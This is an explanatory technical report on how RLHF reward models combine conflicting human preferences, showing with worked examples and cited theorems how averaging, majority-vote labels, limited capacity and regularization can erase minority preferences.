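# Reward model capacity and the erasure of minority preferences

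## How one score is learned from people who disagree

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like that response. Chatbot developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit it with a central role in landmark language models such as InstructGPT. The choices come from many people who sometimes disagree, but each response gets only one score, so training has to combine their preferences into one ranking. This report examines what happens to the preferences of the minority, and how much that depends on the size and simplicity of the reward model.

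Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to repair an old car or sell it. One response simply recommends selling it. The other explains what the decision depends on and suggests seeing a mechanic first. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines annotators who split over this sort of choice, with 60% preferring directness and 40% preferring caveats, and argues that training on the average will produce a direct chatbot that suits the 40% badly. Their choice reflects a different preference rather than a mistake.

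Splits like this are common in real data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments behind two datasets: MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators judged each of 12,000. Leaving out pairs where nobody felt strongly, they found disagreement over the better response in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They sorted samples of the disputed pairs by hand. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones (in one pair, the responses to a question about whether gold or silver makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long). Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. The samples were small and the categories overlap, but most of these disputes look like differences of taste.

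### From choices to scores

Most of the choices come from paid annotators. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer hires a data vendor, agrees with it on detailed instructions, and receives the data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. An annotator sees a conversation with two candidate responses and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some applications also show ordinary users two responses and record which one they pick. Training usually uses which response was preferred but not how strongly. Zhang and colleagues note that when several annotators judge the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice. This removes the 40% before training begins, whatever reward model is used.

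The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt *x*, two responses *y* and *y′*, and a reward model *r*, it sets

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that a person prefers *y* to *y′* depends only on the gap between the two scores, which the logistic function σ converts into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

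Training looks for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. Write *y*⁺ for the response the annotator chose and *y*⁻ for the one the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry loss over *n* comparisons is

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big).$$

Training minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores assign to each recorded choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on differences between rewards. Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's with a force of 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen score minus the rejected score. The force is close to 1 when the scores strongly favour the rejected response and close to 0 when they strongly favour the chosen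 one. For the car question, sixty people push towards the direct response and forty push the other way. The pushes balance when the direct response scores about 0.41 higher, which makes σ(gap) equal to 0.6.

The network that computes the scores is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced. That layer used to predict the next word; in its place goes a scalar head, which computes

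$$r(x,y) = \eta^{\top}\phi(x,y).$$

Here φ(*x*, *y*) is the language model's internal summary of the prompt and response, a list of numbers called features, and η is a list of weights of the same length. Liu and colleagues give the length as 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B.

The next stage is training the chatbot itself. The chatbot generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. A penalty (the KL penalty) keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. The annotators are no longer involved, and the algorithm receives only the scores, so a preference that the scores don't reflect has no influence on it.

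### Capacity, regularization and underfitting

The capacity of a reward model is the range of reward functions it can represent. It depends most visibly on the size of the base model, since a larger network can represent finer distinctions in φ. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) put scalar heads on base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the human judge.

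A developer can also freeze the pretrained network and train only the head. The score is then a weighted sum of features learned before preference training began, and no choice of weights can recover a distinction that those features leave out. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat this setup as a convenient special case, since in many systems the features train along with the head. A developer can also freeze only some of the layers, and the configurations in *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) freeze from 2 to 26.

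Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) restricts how the network can change. Training changes a large weight matrix only by adding an update ΔW = BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, caps the number of independent directions in which the weight matrix can change. An update may use less capacity than its rank allows. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, allowed a rank of 896 and measured an effective rank of 361. Effective rank counts directions according to how evenly the update spreads over them.

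Regularization is anything in training that favours simpler or smaller solutions. It influences which reward function training arrives at, among those the model's capacity makes available. The textbook form is a weight penalty, which adds a term such as (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ stands for all the trainable parameters. Large weights then increase the loss unless they improve the fit enough to offset the penalty, and a larger λ makes the penalty stronger. Weight decay, the common variant, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

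Early stopping ends training before the model fits its training data as closely as it could. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) describes a typical procedure for a small reward model, which holds back a fifth of the training data, measures the loss on it after every pass, stops once three passes in a row bring no improvement, and keeps the best version. Large reward models are often trained with a cruder limit. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a single pass over the data is common practice, though several recent projects had good results with two or more.

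A model with too little capacity or too much regularization underfits, which means it fails to capture a pattern in its training data. Sawada and Goyal's experiments include a clear example, in which they fine-tuned a language model on a mixture of mathematics problems, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa. Standard LoRA reached a perplexity of 4.77 on the mixture, while three much more tightly constrained methods stayed between 9.7 and 11.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The task was next-word prediction, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy.

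However, a reward model can make errors on its training data without underfitting. If it scores the direct response to the car question higher, it gets forty comparisons out of a hundred wrong, but the opposite ranking would get sixty wrong.

### Two kinds of minority preference

In the car example, a hundred people with one question split 60 to 40 for directness. The same totals could come from sixty comparisons on programming questions, where people choose the direct response, and forty on health questions, where they choose the cautious one. These two situations are very different for the reward model.

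In the car example, people disagree about the same two responses to the same prompt. The reward model computes one score gap for that comparison, so it can favour only one response. Adding parameters does not change this, because the model still gives the same output for the same input, and at best 60% of the choices agree with the scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects a person's choice but does not reach the reward model. Their illustration is an assistant for college applicants whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little but does much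 more harm to the poorer students. A larger reward model would have the same problem because it still would not receive the user's income.

In the programming and health example, the minority preference shows up on recognizably different prompts, and one reward function can satisfy everybody. Whether a particular reward model contains that function is a matter of capacity. Let *d*(*y*) be +1 for a direct response and −1 for a cautious one. A very simple reward model has the form *r* = *w*·*d*(*y*). Its gap between the direct and the cautious response is 2*w* on every prompt, so it must favour directness everywhere or nowhere, and again it gets at most 60% right. Now let *m*(*x*) be +1 for programming prompts and −1 for health prompts, and add a second term:

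$$r(x,y) = w\,d(y) + v\,m(x)\,d(y).$$

The gap becomes 2(*w* + *v*) on programming prompts and 2(*w* − *v*) on health prompts. When *v* is greater than the absolute value of *w*, the scores agree with all hundred choices.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) describes the limit in the simpler model as a minimum error for one subgroup. This minimum depends only on the class of models, so more data will not remove it, though a richer representation can lower it. A richer representation helps only when the model can tell the inputs apart. In the car example the inputs are identical, so the remedy is to give the reward model information about who is choosing, or to learn more than one reward function.

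Real preferences do not divide so neatly. Gârbacea observes that a person may want directness in one task and circumspection in another, and that an engineer debugging production code wants different explanations from a student new to programming. The prompt's vocabulary or language sometimes reveals the difference. An applicant who mentions that their family cannot afford tuition also reveals context that would otherwise be hidden. The rates that Zhang and colleagues report, 39% and 24%, cover only disagreement about the same comparison, because several people judged each pair. The rates do not show how often minority preferences come with distinctive prompts.

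### When a preference counts as erased

Researchers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, meaning ones it did not see in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy on a set *S* of such comparisons as the share in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Subgroup accuracy applies the same definition to *S*_g, the comparisons that come from one group:

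$$\mathrm{acc}_{g}(r) = \frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})\in S_g}\Big(\mathbf{1}[r(x,y^{+})>r(x,y^{-})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y^{+})=r(x,y^{-})]\Big).$$

Erasure means that the reward model ranks responses against a group's consistent preference, so that its accuracy on the group's comparisons falls to 50% or below. At 50%, the scores carry no information about what the group wants. Below that, they tend to favor the response the group likes less. The preference must be consistent because members of a group may contradict one another, and then 50% could be the best that any reward model achieves. A reward model fitted to that group's comparisons gives a rough idea of the attainable accuracy.

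Overall accuracy can hide all this. If a reward model predicts preferences with 80% accuracy for a group that supplies 90% of the comparisons, and with 30% accuracy for the group that supplies the rest, its overall accuracy is still 75%. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) similarly notes that averaging over users' unobserved traits can mask what holds within each subgroup, and argues for attention to subgroup effects.

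A reward model can rank a group's preferred responses correctly with little confidence. If it always scores the preferred response just 0.05 higher, it assigns that response a probability of about 51%, but its accuracy for the group is 100%. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite problem, too much confidence, on pairs where annotators disagreed. One of their reward models, trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5, separated the two responses by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.34 points where they had strong and opposite preferences. Closer scores would reflect the disagreement more accurately, but the ranking would still go against one side.

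A reward model can also give groups that ask different questions very different average scores without erasing any group's preferences, because it can still rank each group's responses exactly as its members would. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the gaps between those scores nor the Bradley-Terry probabilities. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of the social and political opinions that reward models favour, accordingly also ranks the possible answers within each question when it compares groups.

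### Four candidate causes

Does a reward model that is too small, too simple or too heavily regularized learn what most people like and erase what fewer people like? There is no shortage of reports that majorities dominate. *PAFO* (2026), which trains separate reward models for different groups, starts from the observation that a reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences. But several mechanisms could produce that pattern, or a similar one in the finished chatbot:

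- **Averaging.** The reward model cannot tell the people apart, so it learns one compromise ranking, which under ideal conditions follows the Borda score (the probability that a random person prefers a response to a random alternative).
- **A reward function that is too simple.** The prompts reveal where the rarer preference applies, but no setting of the model's parameters expresses both preferences at once.
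- **Penalties on rarely observed preferences.** The model could express the rarer preference, but weight penalties or early stopping keep it small because few comparisons support it.
- **Policy training.** The reward model separates two responses by a small gap, and the chatbot's training widens it until one kind of response all but disappears.

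## What a reward model with unlimited capacity does with disagreement

Averaging can erase a preference even when the reward model has all the capacity it could use. The simplest case has one prompt and two responses, with 80% of people preferring A and 20% preferring B. Write *g* for A's score minus B's. Given plenty of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss per comparison is

$$L(g) = -0.8\log\sigma(g) - 0.2\log\sigma(-g).$$

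The slope of the loss is σ(*g*) − 0.8, so the loss is lowest where σ(*g*) = 0.8. There, *g* = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the loss is 0.50. A tie (*g* = 0) would give a loss of 0.69, and the opposite gap (*g* ≈ −1.39), which would suit the minority, would give 1.33.

A larger network cannot improve on this, for the same reason as in the car example. The model correctly predicts that 80% of people prefer A, but it ranks A higher for everyone, which is right for the whole majority and gives 0% accuracy on the minority. The minority's preferences only make the reward gap smaller. If everyone preferred A, training would push the gap up without limit.

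Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, simulated how such a split affects the finished chatbot. Of the simulated people, 60% preferred concise explanations and 40% preferred verbose ones. As the number of pairwise comparisons grew, the chatbot ended up writing only concise explanations, which Xu and colleagues treat as the intended result because most people preferred them. When people chose from longer lists instead, the chatbot wrote verbose explanations. Vote-splitting can cause this. If a list has two concise explanations and one verbose one, the 60% divide evenly between the concise two, so each gets 30% of the choices and the verbose one gets 40%.

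### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

With three or more responses, the outcome depends on how all the comparisons combine. Suppose that for one prompt a developer draws the responses to compare from some distribution *q*, and let *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*. The Borda score of a response is

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

its average share of the vote against a randomly drawn alternative. A response drawn against itself counts as a tie. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put forward a voting rule of this kind in 18th-century France.

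The theorem concerns an ideal case. The training data reveal the true share *P* for every pair, and the reward model can give each response any score it likes, independently of the others. In other words, data and capacity are both unlimited. If the Bradley-Terry loss then has a finite minimum at scores *r*\*, one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

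1. Averaged over all pairs, the loss is
$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim q}\big[P(y\succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$
2. Its derivative with respect to the score of one response *y* is
$$q(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y\succ z)\big].$$
3. At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response, so
$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\sigma(r^{*}(y)-r^{*}(z))\big].$$
4. Let *f*(*t*) be the average of σ(*t* − *r*\*(*z*)) over *z*. Step 3 then reads *B*(*y*) = *f*(*r*\*(*y*)), with the same *f* for every response. Since σ is strictly increasing, so is *f*, and the scores and the Borda scores put the responses in the same order.

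The condition about a finite minimum rules out cases like the unanimous one above, where the gap grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle those cases by adding a penalty on the squared scores. The penalty shrinks the gaps, but they prove that in this ideal setting the ranking is still the Borda order when all pairs are equally common.

Parts of this result are old. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford in 1957. Like Zermelo, they assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), drops that assumption and is the closest to the modern version. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied the result to RLHF, with the annotator's identity as hidden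 context. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, by Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), shows that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a reward model, also raises and lowers the probabilities of responses in Borda order.

Everyone's preferences affect the Borda score, including the minority's, but only through the order in which each person ranks the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile across people's own rankings. This explains the Pell Grant example, where a poor student may need the information badly and a rich student may find it slightly annoying, but the data show only how each student ranks the responses.

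Comparisons alone do not contain enough information to correct this. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so they produce identical data, but B is better than A on average in the first and worse in the second. Any method that uses only the comparisons must get one of them wrong. However, averaging preserves the order when the disagreement is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average value if people's deviations from the average value of a response are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response.

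### A winner that most people don't put first

It would be natural to describe all this as the majority getting its way. With two responses that is correct, but with three it can fail. Suppose 55% of people rank the responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Averaging over the other two responses:

- A gets 55% of the vote against B and 55% against C, so its Borda score is 0.55.
- B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, which averages to 0.725.
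- C gets 45% against A and nothing against B, which averages to 0.225.

B wins, although 55% of people put A first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a similar example with five people and three colours. Red wins although three of the five put blue first, an outcome the paper calls counterintuitive.

If A's score is set to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. These scores imply that 63% of people prefer B to A and 82% prefer B to C, but the actual shares are 45% and 100%. Three scores on a single scale cannot reproduce all three shares, so the fit gets each response's average right and the individual pairs wrong. More parameters would not fix this, because the limit comes from the Bradley-Terry form. Shirali and colleagues prove that even if every person follows a Bradley-Terry model, the population as a whole generally does not.

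B wins because everybody finds it acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring breadth of approval over depth, which protects people from responses they strongly object to but also rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this drawback with three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths. One strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones and the third mildly prefers medium. With their numbers, medium wins about 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others and comes first, so the two-thirds of people with strong preferences don't get the length they want. Long and short summaries both have a higher average value than medium.

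The researchers found something similar in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated separate reward functions for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then ranked the four possible answers. The Borda rule ranked the third answer first, although it was no group's first choice. The average reward ranked the fourth answer, "not at all likely", first.

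The ranking also depends on which responses the developer samples. In the 55/45 example, B beats A only because it does so well against C. If C makes up less than a tenth of the sampled responses, A overtakes B, even though nobody's preferences have changed and C is nobody's favourite. A modest change in the mix of alternatives also changed the winner in the electric-vehicle case. Shirali and colleagues stress that the problem remains with unlimited data.

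Chatbots make this worse by producing many near-copies of one answer, each of which counts as a separate alternative. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. The ranking then depends on how similarity is measured.

Annotators could also exploit the rule. If the 55% pretended to rank the responses A, C, B, the Borda scores would become 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

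### Majority-vote labels and Copeland's rule

Halpern and colleagues explain that the common practice of keeping only the majority's choice for each pair changes the voting rule from Borda count to Copeland's rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. The share *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) becomes 1 if most people prefer *y* and 0 if most prefer *z*. If every pair is equally common, the Borda theorem then implies that a response's score depends on how many other responses it beats in a majority vote.

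In the 55/45 example, A beats both the others and B beats C, so the ranking becomes A, B, C. This is exactly the majority's ranking. (The labels now contradict it nowhere, so the scores have no finite optimum, and it takes a penalty or early stopping to keep them from growing.)

The minority does much worse when the model is trained on majority labels. Training on the individual choices gave the order B, A, C, which agrees with each group on two of the three pairs, so both groups have a subgroup accuracy of 67%. Training on majority labels raises accuracy to 100% for the 55% group and lowers it to 33% for the 45% group, which counts as erasure. The developer's preprocessing causes this erasure before capacity or regularization can have any effect.

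*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when each comparison has a single evaluator. A pair's only label is automatically its majority label. But if people split 80 to 20 on every pair, one label in five would reflect the minority's preference, and a reward model that generalizes across similar pairs would still average over both kinds of label.

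Majority verdicts can also contradict each other. If one group ranks three responses A, B, C, a second group of equal size ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can agree with all three verdicts.

A developer can also deliberately choose a different rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes loss functions meant to approximate Copeland's rule, or Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the share of people who prefer one response to another, then applying a voting rule. The Borda, majority and Copeland rankings can all be computed from those shares without retraining. None of these options helps the 20% in the two-response case, since any ranking of A and B goes against somebody's preference.

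### The "impossibility" result of MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) quantify the distance between the shared reward function and the one a group would have on its own. They call their main theorem an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward.

They assume a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, *r* = θᵀφ(*x*, *y*), where the length of the feature vector φ is never more than *D*. Group *u* supplies a share *s*ᵤ of the comparisons. Let θᵤ be the weights that fit group *u* alone and θ\* the weights that fit everyone together, both with unlimited data. Lemma 1 is the bound

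$$\|\theta^{*}-\theta_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon_u\,(1-s_u)}{4D}.$$

The term εᵤ measures how unusual the group's preferences are. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities, which for a single pair of responses is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of choosing the first response. With more groups, it measures how much farther *u* is from some reference group than any other group is. The bound is largest for a group with unusual preferences and a small share of the data.

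The proof for two groups is short. The pooled choice probability is a weighted average of the two groups' probabilities, so it differs from group *u*'s by exactly 1 − *s*ᵤ times the difference between those probabilities. A Bradley-Terry probability changes by at most 4*D* per unit change in the reward model's weights, so weights that produce probabilities this different must be at least the stated distance apart.

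In the earlier 80/20 split, if people choose their group's favourite 90% of the time, ε is 0.8. With a single feature equal to +1 for A and −1 for B, *D* is 1 and the lemma's bound for the minority is 0.16. The true distance is about 1.62, ten times as large, so the bound holds but is far from tight.

The proof also assumes that some reward function reproduces the pooled probabilities exactly. This is true with one pair, but the 55/45 example shows that it can fail with three responses, and Shirali and colleagues prove that it usually does.

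Theorem 1 extends the bound to the finished chatbot. The alignment gap of group *u* compares two chatbots by the group's own reward, with the KL penalty included: one trained for the group alone and one trained on the shared reward. The gap is how far the second falls short. In the paper's statement,

$$\text{Gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{64\,\beta^{2}L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_u\,(1-s_u)}{D^{2}}.$$

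Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features and is zero if some features are redundant. *L* is one divided by the smallest probability that the chatbot gives to any response. The last step of the proof contains a mistake. It bounds the gap by the square of the distance in Lemma 1 but doesn't square the factor εᵤ(1 − *s*ᵤ), and correcting this makes the bound smaller. The bound was already tiny for a real language model, because such a model gives most possible responses a probability near zero, which makes *L* enormous. The corrected proof still shows that the gap is above zero whenever εᵤ and λ_min are.

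The "impossibility" result is much weaker than the word suggests. It amounts to saying that one reward function cannot equal two different ones. Suppose one group prefers A to B 90% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. Then ε is 0.3 and the bound is positive for both groups, but the shared reward ranks A first, as both groups do. The theorem guarantees some difference from each group's ideal, but that difference may be only in the strength of the preference, with no ranking wrong. The "minority" in the proof is the group whose preferences are farthest from the rest, whatever its size. Neither bound depends on the size of the reward model, so a larger model would not remove them.

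### One reward model, four group ratios

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on mixtures of two groups with opposite tastes. One group wanted responses that an elementary school student could easily understand. The other wanted responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. GPT-4 played the annotators, following a written instruction for each group, and the base model was Tulu2-7B, with 7 billion parameters. The researchers varied the ratio of users in the two groups and measured accuracy on held-out users:

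| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

By the 50% standard, the minority's preference is erased at ratios of 2:1 and above. The overall figures average the two groups with equal weight. If the test had weighted them by their training proportions, overall accuracy at 10:1 would have been about 69%, the same as at 1:1, and would not have revealed the erasure.

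The pattern of decline in the minority's accuracy is consistent with averaging. When two groups disagree about a pair, the shared ranking depends only on which group is larger. The minority should therefore lose the disputed pairs as soon as it becomes a minority, and lose little more as it shrinks. Its accuracy fell by 22 points between 1:1 and 2:1, then by only 7 more between 2:1 and 10:1. But at 1:1 the two groups' accuracies add up to 137%. They would add up to 100% if the groups had judged the same pairs and always disagreed, so the groups must have either agreed on many pairs or judged different ones.

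This evidence is suggestive at best. Each group had only ten test users, and an AI system following a one-line instruction probably disagrees more cleanly than people do. Most importantly, the experiment varied the group ratio but used the same base model in every run, so it cannot show whether a larger or smaller reward model would have done better.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is harder to explain by averaging. In it, 80% of the simulated people preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. A GPT-2 chatbot trained on the combined reward wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. In the ideal case, a review's Borda score would be 80% its positivity percentile plus 20% its brevity percentile. Since a review can be both positive and short, the best one would do well on both. Unless longer reviews also tended to be more positive,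 something besides averaging must have contributed, such as a poorly fitted reward model or the policy training.

### Detecting hidden context

A developer who cannot remove the disagreement would at least benefit from knowing where it is, but an ordinary reward model gives little indication. A reward gap of 1.39 between A and B could mean that 80% of people firmly prefer A, or that everyone slightly prefers A and chooses inconsistently.

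Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance *v*, which describe a normal distribution. The loss for a comparison is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y^{+})-\mu(y^{-})}{\sqrt{v(y^{+})+v(y^{-})}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction inside shrinks when either response has a large variance, so the model can account for inconsistent choices by raising the variance of the responses involved. A second version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement and other hidden influences on people's choices, so unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty it need not vanish as the data grow.

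For a whole dataset, a single figure summarizes how much the visible text explains:

$$r^{2} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[v(y)]}.$$

An *r*² near 1 means that scores vary mostly between responses, and a low *r*² means that much of the variation comes from something hidden. The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons are about which response is more helpful and others are about which is less harmful. The reward model was not told which kind each comparison was. The first version gave an *r*² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two together. The second gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

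The extra information can also change which response scores higher. The researchers took 187 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each with one safe and one harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The ten-score version did so 32.1% of the time when they compared average scores. Comparing near-worst-case scores instead (the first percentile of each distribution) lowered the rate to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The same approach might protect a minority that strongly objects to a response, though it would also favour bland responses over ones that some people love.

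The method can flag a response as contentious, but it does not identify who disagrees or what they would prefer. It can also mistake carelessness for disagreement, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count noisy choices as hidden context too. With a single pair split 80/20, the data determine only the value of the fraction in the loss, about 0.84, so a small difference in means with a small variance fits as well as a large difference with a large variance. Telling these cases apart requires comparisons with other responses, and sometimes a record of who made each comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two can be enough under certain assumptions about the reward functions.

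At first, the context in the HH-RLHF experiment was not really hidden. Most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to get harmful answers, and most in the helpfulness data were innocent requests, so the prompt usually indicated which standard applied. A single reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model and trained on both could therefore follow the two conflicting standards, scoring responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to innocent ones by helpfulness. To hide the context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

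## When the reward function is too simple to express a rarer preference

Even when the prompt shows which preference applies, a reward model may be too simple to use that information. Suppose 90% of a developer's comparisons come from ordinary prompts, where people choose the direct response over the cautious one 80% of the time. The other 10% come from health prompts, where people choose the cautious response 80% of the time.

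The earlier one-weight model, *r* = *w*·*d*(*y*), scores only directness, so it predicts the same probability of a direct choice on every prompt. The best single prediction is the overall share of direct choices, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and training sets the score gap, 2*w*, to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The direct response scores higher on every prompt, so accuracy is 80% on ordinary prompts and 20% on health prompts, which counts as erasure.

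When the second term, *v*·*m*(*x*)*d*(*y*), is restored, with *m*(*x*) at +1 on ordinary prompts and −1 on health prompts, training sets *w* to 0 and *v* to about 0.69. The model now predicts that people will choose the direct response 80% of the time on ordinary prompts and 20% on health prompts, and its accuracy is 80% on both. No reward model could do better, because people depart from the usual choice one time in five.

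Even so, the average loss falls only from 0.573 to 0.500. The loss on health prompts falls much further, from 1.138 to 0.500, but they make up only a tenth of the data, and the loss on ordinary prompts barely changes (0.510 to 0.500). If health prompts made up 1% of the data, the new feature would lower the average loss by 0.008 and raise overall accuracy from 79.4% to 80%. A developer tracking those two numbers could easily decide that the feature wasn't worth adding.

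### Which distinctions training keeps

A real reward model can represent many distinctions, though not every one that matters to somebody. Training favours the distinctions that lower the average loss most, and a rare preference has to compete with distinctions that change no ranking at all. Suppose half of the ordinary prompts are about programming, where 97% of choices go to the direct response, and half are about history, where 63% do. The average is still 80%. The model has its directness weight and room for one extra feature:

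| Extra feature | Programming accuracy | History accuracy | Health accuracy | Overall accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 63% | 20% | 74% | 0.573 |
| Separates health from the rest | 97% | 63% | 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
| Separates programming from the rest | 97% | 63% | 20% | 74% | 0.439 |
| Both (needs more room) | 97% | 63% | 80% | 80% | 0.407 |

Training would select the programming feature. This feature corrects no rankings, but it lets the model predict 97% instead of 74% on programming prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss falls when a correct prediction becomes more confident. The model would therefore lose the health preference first, even though keeping it would make the model more accurate.

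More data in the same proportions would not help the one-weight model, which would just estimate the figure of 0.74 more precisely. Collecting extra health comparisons would not help much either. Once they made up more than half of the data, the weight would change sign, and the model would have 20% accuracy on the ordinary prompts instead of the health prompts.

*No-Free-Fairness* proves a general result about limited model classes. Take a subgroup that makes up a share *p* of the data. Let *a*(*h*) be the average cost of a model *h* over everyone, where cost can be any non-negative measure, such as the error rate. Let *a*_b(*h*) be its cost on the subgroup and *a*_rest(*h*) its cost on everyone else. Finally, let *a*_b\* be the lowest cost on the subgroup that any model in the class achieves. If *a*_b\* is above zero, every model in the class satisfies

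$$a(h) \;\ge\; \rho\, a_b^{*}\,\big(1 - p\,\mathbf{1}[\rho>1]\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{a_{\text{rest}}(h)}{a_b(h)}.$$

The proof bounds the overall cost, *p*·*a*_b(*h*) + (1 − *p*)·ρ·*a*_b(*h*), from below. If ρ is at most 1, the cost is at least ρ·*a*_b(*h*). If ρ is greater than 1, dropping the first term shows that the cost is at least (1 − *p*)·ρ·*a*_b(*h*). In both cases, *a*_b(*h*) is at least *a*_b\*.

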